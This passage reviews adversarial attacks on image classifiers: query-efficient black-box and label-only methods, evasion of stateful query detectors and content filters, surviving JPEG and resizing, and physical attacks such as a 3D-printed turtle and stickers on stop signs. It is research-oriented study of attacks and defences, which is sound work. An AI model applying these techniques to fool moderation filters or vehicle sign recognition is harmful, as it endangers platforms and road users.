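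An attacker who sees only labels needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues added slight random noise to 50 copies of the image and checked how highly the classifier ranked the target label for each. When the service returns a single label, this means counting how many copies receive the target label. An image that barely qualifies as a dog loses the label under noise more often than one well inside the class, so the count works as a rough score that NES can raise. But each score now takes 50 queries, and a gradient estimate from 50 paired directions takes 5,000. The attack succeeded for 90% of 100 photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as when the scores were visible.

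The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. Google had trained this model on its own data, unlike the Google-hosted one that Papernot and colleagues attacked. The service returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that did not add up to one, and Google had not published the full list of labels. Starting with a photograph of a dog, the partial-information attack produced an image that looks like a group of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" was still on the list at 84%. The budget was 0.1, twice that of the other experiments. The paper shows only one image and gives no query count, so the test shows that a targeted attack on a commercial service was possible, but not how often it would work or how many queries it would need.

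These results are from 2018, and query counts have fallen a long way since.

### Random search

Some of the most efficient score-based attacks use random search instead of estimating a gradient. They make a random change to the image, submit it, and keep the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. Otherwise they discard the change and try another.

SimBA takes one direction at a time from a fixed set, all at right angles to one another, and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it. Square Attack, published in 2020, starts from a pattern designed to disturb convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. It then adds squares of various sizes and colours until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so changing a whole square at once can have a large effect.

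*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares both with its own method, RIBA. RIBA trains a very small network on the results of earlier queries to predict how well a perturbation will work. Before submitting the next image, it improves the perturbation many times against these predictions, which replaces queries with computation on the attacker's own machine.

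The researchers attacked 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries each. On Inception v3, Square Attack changed the label of 99.6% of them, with a median of 31 queries per success. The average was higher, at 221, because the hardest 5% took 2,779 queries on average. SimBA succeeded on 84.8%, with a median of 1,021 queries. RIBA had a median of 66, but needed only 2,069 queries on average for its hardest 5%.

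On a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Square Attack's median rose to 102 queries, while RIBA's was 79. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's starting pattern. But RIBA's average was higher, at 311 queries against 204, so neither method is clearly better.

The drop from 11,550 queries to 31 overstates the progress. Both figures are for Inception v3 with the same budget, but Ilyas and colleagues, who needed 11,550, aimed at a randomly chosen class, while any wrong label counted as a success in the 31-query attack.

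Krone and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses by not having gradients. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using 100 images. RIBA fooled it on 18% of them and needed a median of 414 queries. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the gradients, also reached 18%. The sample is small, but in this test the lack of gradients did not lower the attacker's success rate.

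### Searching along the boundary with labels alone

Label-only attacks usually start with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original image. A targeted attack starts with a photograph of the target class, while an untargeted one can start with random noise or a photograph of something else. The attacker then moves the starting image towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Because the queries are used to shrink the perturbation, a query count means little without the size of the resulting perturbation.

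Boundary Attack, the earliest well-known method of this kind, follows the decision boundary, which separates images the model labels correctly from those it doesn't. The attacker alternates between a random step along the boundary and a step towards the original image, and keeps the new image only if its label is still wrong. Many of the random steps are wasted. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that the original version of the attack needed over 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on ImageNet.

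HopSkipJump chooses its steps with less guesswork, beginning with a binary search along the line between the current image and the original. The attacker submits the midpoint, keeps the half of the line where the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

At the boundary point xₜ, the attacker submits n copies with small random changes and calculates

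v = (1/n) · Σᵢ φ(xₜ + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

where φ is +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one, and δ is a small step size. This resembles the NES formula, with a plain yes or no in place of the change in loss. It works only close to the boundary, because elsewhere all the copies get the same label. The result, v, points roughly straight away from the region of correct labels. The attacker moves the image in that direction and runs another binary search towards the original, which should meet the boundary at a closer point than before. Then the cycle starts again.

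More recent untargeted attacks search only for the sign of each pixel value's change, because an effective perturbation under an L∞ budget often moves every value by the full amount. RayS starts by moving all values in the same direction. It then flips the signs of large blocks, keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. ADBA saves queries by comparing pairs of flips instead of measuring each one's exact distance to the boundary.

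*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which starts from a better guess. Without using any queries, DPAttack derives a pattern of signs from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail. It then flips connected regions of that pattern. The table shows how often each method changed ResNet-50's label on 200 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that adjusts its settings to each image.

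| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HopSkipJump hardly improved after 500 queries, which suggests that the test's settings suited it badly. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is probably more informative.

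With a limit of 5,000 queries, DPAttack needed a median of 39, close to the 31 that Square Attack needed with full scores. The two figures come from different networks, but they suggest that hiding the scores no longer gives much protection against an untargeted attack. Some models are harder to fool, such as a large version of CLIP, on which DPAttack succeeded for 39.5% of images within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000.

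Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested DPAttack on four commercial labelling services. With a budget of 0.05, it succeeded for 100% of images on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. These attacks were untargeted, so some successes may only have replaced one reasonable label with another.

Choosing which wrong label the model gives still takes many more queries. Swaminathan and Akgün studied these targeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, with the attacker seeing only the predicted label. Their method, TEA, starts with a photograph of the target class and blends the original image into its smooth areas first, leaving the edges, which help preserve the target label. TEA took 251 queries on average to reduce the distance between the two images by 60%, compared with 845 for the next best method.

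A 60% reduction still leaves a very visible change. On ResNet-50, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 41.1, a typical change of about 27 out of 255 per pixel value. The distance fell to about 12 after 5,000 queries and about 2.6 after 20,000. For these longer runs, the researchers switched to an existing boundary-based method once TEA stopped making progress. The change at 5,000 queries is roughly comparable to Ilyas and colleagues' budget of 0.05, or 13 out of 255, although they capped the change to each value and this is a typical change. They had needed 2.7 million queries, so the number of queries needed for a targeted label-only attack has fallen by a factor of several hundred. That number is still near or above the limits that Swaminathan and Akgün consider realistic.

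### Why a query count can mislead

All these figures treat one query as costing the same as another. Salmani and colleagues argue that this is often wrong. Suppose an attacker wants an automatic filter to accept a picture that breaks a platform's rules. A query that the filter accepts costs little, but one that it flags may count as a violation and bring the account closer to suspension. The total cost is then

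total cost = c* · (number of flagged queries) + (number of unflagged queries)

where c* says how many unflagged queries one flagged query is worth. Ordinary query counts assume that c* is 1.

The researchers use the social network X as an example. An account there can make up to 2,400 posts a day but faces suspension after roughly 5 to 10 violations. About half of the queries in a typical label-only attack fall on the flagged side of the boundary, because both binary search and HopSkipJump's estimate of v sample the two sides about equally. With a limit of ten violations, the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts. An attack that takes 1,000 queries, a small number in the table above, would use up 50 accounts.

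Counting only flagged queries is also misleading. Earlier "stealthy" attacks minimized flagged queries, but Salmani and colleagues report that such an attack could make about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If an attacker has to open a new account after using up each day's allowance, the hundred flagged queries would take 10 accounts and the million unflagged ones about 400.

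Their own method tests a point closer to the unflagged end of the line than the midpoint, and the higher c* is, the closer that point lies to that end. This takes more queries but fewer flagged ones. With c* at 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much. They make a similar adjustment to the estimate of v. In some settings, the changes reduced the total cost or the perturbation size by up to 40%.

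Attacks can be measured by the number of rounds of queries as well as the number of images submitted. Krone and colleagues found that RIBA averaged 107 queries per image on CIFAR-10 when it submitted them one at a time, but needed only 13 rounds when it submitted 64 at once. Those 13 rounds add up to over 800 submitted images, so batching saves time but costs more if the service charges per submission.

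### Defences that look for series of similar queries

A single query from one of these attacks may look like an ordinary photograph, but the series is unusual because it consists of near-copies of one image. In stateful detection, the operator records past queries and looks for groups of suspiciously similar images, whereas the detectors covered later examine each image on its own.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes two earlier designs. One converts each image into a short list of numbers and compares it with those from the same account's other queries. The other, Blacklight, rounds the pixel values to remove most small differences, cuts the image into segments and calculates a fingerprint for each. It flags a query if enough of its fingerprints match those in a database of all earlier queries.

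When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran six earlier label-only attacks against Blacklight, it detected five every time and the sixth 95% of the time, after only 2 to 11 queries on average.

But innocent users also send similar images. A security camera pointed at a car park, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 series of each kind, with 50 queries per series. With its recommended settings on ImageNet, Blacklight flagged all 100 attacks, but also 96 series of camera stills, 76 series of noisy copies of one picture and 18 series of unrelated photographs. If one series in a thousand were an attack and the rest were unrelated photographs, Blacklight would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack it caught. Adjusting the settings removed the false alarms in this test, but Blacklight then caught only 41 of the 100 attacks.

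Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check. An attack chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift over the series. The researchers expect it to fluctuate without a trend in a series of camera stills. Their method first collects similar queries. The similarity test can be fairly loose because the second check is meant to remove the extra false alarms. Once the method has at least 15 similar queries, it applies a standard statistical test for whether each probability depends on earlier ones. The combined method flagged all 100 attacks and none of the innocent series on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a mixed stream of queries, where the attacks were harder to pick out, 6% of the ImageNet queries it flagged were innocent, compared with 42% for Blacklight.

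Real camera feeds may be harder to handle than the ones in the test, because the classifier's confidence could drift as a street gets dark or a car approaches, just as it does during an attack. The second check also takes time. On ImageNet, the method identified attacks within 45 queries on average, which was quick enough to catch attacks that needed tens of thousands of queries. Square Attack and DPAttack, with medians of 31 and 39 queries, could often finish first. Later attacks have also evaded some defences that track queries.

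## Does a perturbation survive saving, resizing and compression?

An attacker who queries a service sends it an image file. The service decodes the file and usually resizes and crops the image to fit its model before running the classifier. How much of a perturbation survives these steps depends on its size, its pattern, and whether the attacker accounted for the processing.

### Rounding

Attack algorithms calculate with fractions, but common image files store only whole numbers, so pixel values are rounded when the image is saved. If an attack raises a value of 120 by 0.4, the file stores 120 and the change disappears, while a rise of 0.6 is stored as 121, which increases the change to 1.

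Rounding doesn't weaken a fast gradient step with a budget of 2/255, because the step moves each pixel value from one whole number to another. It does more harm to attacks that look for the smallest change, since it erases any perturbation that stays below half a level everywhere. It also hinders attacks that search by query, because copies of an image that differ by a fraction of a level may become the same file, and the attacker then learns nothing from querying the second copy.

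### JPEG compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) describes the steps. The encoder first separates brightness from colour. It averages the colour values over 2-by-2 pixel squares, so a colour change that alternates from one pixel to the next cancels out. It then cuts the image into 8-by-8 blocks of values and represents each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its frequency coefficient.

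Most of the loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result, and the decoder later multiplies by the same step size:

recovered coefficient = step × round(coefficient / step)

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 35 becomes 35/16 ≈ 2.19, which rounds to 2, so the decoder recovers 32. A perturbation that adds 3 has no effect, because 38/16 ≈ 2.38 also rounds to 2. A perturbation that adds 6 gives 41/16 ≈ 2.56, which rounds to 3, so the decoder recovers 48, and the attacker's change of 6 reaches the classifier as a change of 16.

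The steps are mostly larger for finer patterns, because people are less sensitive to fine detail. At quality 50, the brightness step is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Quality 75 halves all the steps and quality 25 doubles them.

This is why compression removes fine-grained perturbations more easily than smooth ones. Suppose a coefficient starts exactly on a value the file can store, so it must change by more than half a step to avoid being rounded back. Brightening all 64 pixels of a block by ε levels adds 8ε to the flat coefficient. At quality 50, half a step for that coefficient is 8, so ε must exceed 1. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε to match the finest checkerboard, that pattern's coefficient changes by about 6.6ε. Half a step is then 49.5, so ε must exceed 7.5.

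Many fooling attacks produce fine-grained perturbations because they choose the direction of change separately for every pixel value. An attacker can avoid this by changing only some of the frequency patterns that make up an image. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) presents such an attack, including a version that changes only the low frequencies, which are the smooth patterns.

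### Resizing and cropping

Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest way to shrink an image, keeps one pixel from each small area and ignores the others. Going from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21, so about 95% of a perturbation never reaches the classifier. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels, and bicubic resizing uses sixteen. Averaging partly cancels changes in opposite directions but preserves changes in the same direction, which again favours smooth perturbations. Cropping a 256 by 256 image to 224 by 224 removes the outer 23% of the pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

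Resizing can also help an attacker. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker builds a large image that turns into a different picture when it is shrunk. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker needs to change only the one pixel in 21 that the service keeps. The classifier may label the small picture correctly, but that isn't the picture people saw. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this weakness with an attack on the classifier itself and found that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks were ineffective against the combination.

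### Compression as a defence

If ordinary processing damages perturbations, an operator could deliberately add more. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested this with JPEG compression. They reasoned that ImageNet photographs are already JPEGs, so a perturbation probably moves an image away from anything compression would produce, and compressing it again might move it back. They attacked the OverFeat network with the fast gradient sign method, then compressed the images at quality 75. The network classified 58% of the ImageNet validation images correctly without an attack.

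| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack at the smallest budget, and 8 of the 49 lost at the largest. This fits the arithmetic above, since at quality 75 a checkerboard change of one level is well under half a step, while a change of 5 or 10 levels can exceed half a step.

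Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any change of the same strength would help. They took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so JPEG's benefit depends on which pixels it changes and in which direction. They still called compression far from a solution, because even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

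Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, were more optimistic. They tried JPEG compression and coarser rounding of the pixel values, but had more success with two methods that rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation reconstructs a smoother picture from a random selection of pixels, and image quilting replaces small patches with similar patches from clean images. Both worked best when the network had also been trained on transformed images. The best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the network but not the defence, and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the methods being random and not differentiable, which makes it hard to compute a gradient through them.

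Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) replied, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that many such defences only hide the gradient. Rounding, for example, has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change in a coefficient almost never alters the rounded result. An attacker who runs projected gradient descent through the compression step therefore gets a gradient of zeros and makes no progress, but this doesn't show that there are fewer adversarial examples nearby.

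Their remedy was to use the real processing to compute the classifier's output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. A compressed photograph looks much like the original, so the simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged. If the processing is random, the attacker can average over many versions of it, a method called expectation over transformation. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the substitute gradient broke most defences based on preprocessing.

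The results of Guo and colleagues may still hold for attackers who don't know about the defence. Some proponents of compression also made weaker claims for it. *Shield* (2018), for example, presents a JPEG-based defence but recommends using it only alongside other defences.

### Putting JPEG into the attack

Shin and Song had already shown in 2017 how to attack through JPEG. All its steps except the rounding have ordinary gradients, so they replaced the rounding with a close approximation:

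approx(r) = round(r) + (r − round(r))³

Here r is a coefficient divided by its step. The approximation is never more than 0.125 from the true rounded value, but its slope, 3(r − round(r))², is almost never zero. The slope is about 0.11 for the coefficient of 35 and the step of 16, and 0.57 for a coefficient of 39 with the same step, which is close to rounding up. For a checkerboard coefficient of 5 with a step of 99, it is only 0.008. An attack that follows this gradient therefore favours coefficients where a small change can survive over those that compression would reset to zero.

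They tested this on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often a targeted attack with ten steps and a budget of 7/255 produced the chosen label. The rows show the compression the attacker allowed for, and the columns show the compression the operator used.

| Attack allowed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
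| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four cases | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack that ignored compression almost never survived the lower quality levels. Optimising for one level helped at that level but made the attack nearly useless without compression. Optimising one image for all four cases worked much better, for the same reason that an ensemble of surrogates improves transfer. But the operator used the same quality levels the attacker had prepared for, so the table doesn't show how well the attack would work at a level in between.

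Untargeted attacks depended less on accounting for compression. With a budget of 3/255, the repeated attack that ignored compression reduced accuracy to 9.5% at quality 75, and the version that allowed for all four cases reduced it to 1.1%. Quality 25 gave more protection, with 44.2% accuracy against the first attack and 10.6% against the second, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 70.7% to 60.2%.

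Shi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, avoid the need for an approximation by using the gradient to decide how to round each coefficient. A coefficient of 35, for example, might become 48 instead of 32. The result is already a JPEG file, so saving it doesn't weaken the perturbation. A website that compresses the file again with different rounding steps could still damage it.

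Two studies from 2026 measured how processing affects classifiers that separate AI-generated images from photographs. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altered generated images without accounting for compression, then compressed or blurred them. JPEG compression at quality 90 restored a little of the classifiers' accuracy. Stronger compression removed this gain because it also made unaltered images harder to classify. The altered images generally still passed as real.

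*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) included resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion in its attack. The attack changed only a strip covering 22% of the image's height, by at most 16 levels. The share of generated images that the classifier accepted as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. But the paper also gives a rise from 1.0% to 35.6% for what appears to be the same kind of attack, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also don't include an attack that ignored the processing, so they don't show how much the attacker gained by allowing for it.

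### When the attacker doesn't know the processing

Processing that gives little protection against a white-box attacker may still hinder an attacker who sees only labels. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini tested this in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), using a ResNet-18 classifier, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 queries per photograph. The table shows the average straight-line distance between the original and the adversarial example for untargeted HopSkipJump, the boundary attack described in the previous section. A smaller distance means a more successful attack. All resizing was from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, and the researchers tuned the attack's settings for each case.

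| Processing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a larger, sevenfold increase, from 3.7 to 28.5, for nearest-neighbour resizing with the attack's default settings. Tuning alone reduced the 28.5 to 16.5.

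Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers measured distance. The larger image has about 21 times as many pixel values, and changing all of them by the same amount gives a total distance about 4.6 times as large. A distance of 16.5 in the large image and one of 3.6 in the small image both correspond to a typical change of about 2.4 levels per value. So the attack that ignored nearest-neighbour resizing didn't need stronger noise, but most of its changes were to pixels that the classifier never received. Bilinear resizing and JPEG required stronger noise, with typical changes of 3.7 and 6.0 levels.

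To account for cropping or resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues submit images that are already the size the model expects, which the service leaves unchanged. Once they have a small adversarial example, they calculate the smallest change to the large original that makes it shrink to that example. Resizing only computes weighted sums of pixels, so this calculation has an exact solution.

Rounding and JPEG need a different approach because the attacker can't bypass them. The method applies the processing to its random test images before submitting them, so the images differ only in ways that can reach the classifier. It then passes the estimated gradient back through a differentiable version of the processing. The attack needed a distance of 1.5 with JPEG, compared with 3.6 without compression. This may be because quantisation can enlarge a change, as it did when 6 became 16.

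All of this requires knowing how the service processes an image. Sitawarin and colleagues guess the processing and then test the guess. They construct two images that differ by one level in a single pixel value but receive different labels, so almost any further disturbance is likely to change one of the labels. They then alter both images in ways that would make no difference if the guess were right. If the labels stay the same through repeated trials, the guess is probably correct.

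On models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, identifying the processing took about 50 queries for common resizing methods, 52 for cropping and 70 for JPEG. When the resized image could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, it took 632 queries on average. An attacker has to do this only once and can then use the result for every image. Even with up to 50,000 queries, the attack that ignored the processing never reached as small a distance as the one that accounted for it, and the distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries.

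Sitawarin and colleagues say that their attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone, but their results support this only for some kinds of processing. After bilinear resizing, the distance was still two-thirds larger than with no processing. The gap was wider when they combined several steps, as real services do. With resizing, cropping and JPEG at quality 60, accounting for the processing reduced the distance for a targeted attack from 283.1 to 153.7. The smaller distance corresponds to a typical change of about 22 levels per pixel value, compared with about 13 for the same attack on the model alone.

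## Can a printed image or object keep fooling a camera?

A service usually processes every uploaded file in the same way, so an attacker can work out the processing and allow for it. An attacker has less control over what a camera captures. Printing shifts the colours, the lens and sensor add blur and noise, and the picture changes whenever the camera, the object or the light moves.

### Photographing printed images

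Kurakin and colleagues printed pairs of unaltered and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. QR codes in the corners let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images, which Inception v3 then classified. The researchers did nothing to prepare the perturbations for the camera.

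To measure the damage, they defined a destruction rate:

destruction rate = (adversarial examples labelled correctly after the photograph) / (adversarial examples that fooled the classifier before it)

Both counts exclude images that the classifier got wrong even without a perturbation. If 40 adversarial examples fooled the classifier as files, but it labelled photos of five of them correctly, the destruction rate would be 12.5%.

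Each experiment used 102 images. In the table, the two accuracy columns and the first destruction rate column use randomly chosen images. The last column uses only images whose adversarial versions had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence.

| Attack and budget | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
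| Single step, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Repeated steps, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Single step, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Repeated steps, 2/255 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class, 2/255 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

In the same six experiments, the network correctly labelled 66% to 80% of the photographs of unaltered images. At the larger budget, the attack that targets the least likely class was by far the strongest on image files but the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. The single-step attack was almost as strong after printing as before.

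The likely reason is that repeated steps produce a finer perturbation. The single-step method changes every pixel value by the maximum amount allowed, while the repeated methods keep adjusting to the network's response at particular pixel values and do not always change a pixel by that much. A photograph alters those values slightly, which is enough to undo the adjustment. The images selected because they fooled the network with high confidence support this explanation. They survived better than others with the single-step method, as one would expect, but worse with the repeated methods, so the extra confidence there seems to have come from details that the camera destroyed.

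Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to make simple changes to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the adversarial examples made with single or repeated steps, and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those made with repeated-step methods.

The destruction rate counts any wrong label as survival, so it doesn't show how often a photograph kept the label the attacker chose. The experiment also used roughly the same viewing position throughout.

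### The dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera makes such attacks mostly harmless. A car approaching a stop sign films it from many distances and angles. If a perturbation works at only a few of them, the car can take a majority vote over the video frames and still stop.

The researchers mainly targeted YOLO, an object detector. Object detectors are networks that find the objects in a scene, draw a box around each and label it. They are unrelated to the detectors that look for adversarial examples. The researchers printed unaltered and adversarial stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by repeated steps. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no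 difference.

Greater distance did not always help the detector, though. When 30 signs were altered in a single step to fool a sign classifier, YOLO detected 47% of them at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the unaltered versions. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7%, compared with 30%. These perturbations were coarser, and Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest.

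These experiments tested attacks optimised for a single view, so they could not rule out a perturbation that works across many views. Lu and colleagues recognised this and posed it as an open question.

About a week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer" until he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which adds 0.6 pixels to the width of a 299-pixel image. But when he optimised the picture over random scales, rotations and shifts, Inception v3 still gave the wrong label under all of them.

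### Optimising for many views

The method is expectation over transformation, which also defeats randomised preprocessing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, look for the x′ that maximises

E over t from T [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

T is the range of conditions the attacker wants to cover, and t is one condition drawn from it at random, such as a rotation of 12 degrees in dim light. The classifier receives t(x′), the altered picture under that condition, rather than x′ itself, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability it gives to the target label y*. The distance d compares the altered and original pictures under the same condition, using a colour scale that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets how much that distance counts. E is the average over the conditions in T.

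Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a batch of random conditions, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean gradient.

Suppose an attacker picks the perturbation with the highest mean margin across three views, where the margin is the target label's score minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds in a view if the margin there is positive. A perturbation with margins of +3, −1 and −1 fools the classifier in one view and has a mean margin of about 0.33. Another with margins of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3 fools it in all three and has a mean of 0.4, so the attacker picks the second.

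A perturbation could still have a high mean margin while working in only one view. If the first perturbation's best margin were +30 instead of +3, its mean would be 9.3, but it would still fail in every other view. The objective avoids this problem by averaging log-probabilities instead of margins. If only one other class competes with the target, margins of +3 and −1 correspond to probabilities of 95% and 27%, and the first perturbation's mean log-probability is −0.89. Raising +3 to +30 improves it only to −0.88, because a probability cannot exceed one. The second perturbation scores higher, at −0.51. An attacker therefore gains more by turning failures into narrow successes than by increasing the margin in a view that already works.

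### A turtle that passes for a rifle

For a solid object, x is the texture, the coloured pattern on its surface, and each t draws the object from a random viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back to the texture. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 drawings and replaced at least eight at every step.

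They first tested the method in simulation, on ten objects with 20 randomly chosen targets each. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label to 83.4% of the random views of an object. Then they had two objects 3D-printed in colour. For these they also simulated camera noise, brightness changes from half to double, and colour errors, since colours varied noticeably from one print to the next.

| Printed object | Target label | Photographs given the target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
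|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The researchers took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. Inception v3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give an adversarial print the target label, it often chose a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstates the result by saying the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", when this happened in 82% of the photographs.

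The turtle result resolves the question Lu and colleagues raised about angle, because the optimisation covered every rotation. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the farthest simulated camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. The attack was also white-box, and two objects are too few to establish a general success rate.

### Stickers on road signs

A car drives up to a sign, so there the distance changes a great deal. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, plus computer-made changes to cropping and brightness. They thought that simulated views alone might miss some physical effects. Their method minimises

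λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the rest of the sign and the background. Tᵢ tilts and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. J is the loss for the target label y*, f is the classifier, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To choose the positions, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then put stickers where the changes had concentrated and optimised again.

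The researchers attacked two small classifiers they had trained. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs plus American stop signs and reaches 95.7% accuracy. The targets were speed limit signs. The stationary test used 15 positions from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving test, a phone on a car filmed the approach from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and they classified every tenth frame.

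| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary test | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Black and white rectangles | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with rectangles a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or closer. Stickers also fooled Inception v3, which labelled a microwave "phone" in 9 of 10 positions and a coffee mug "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

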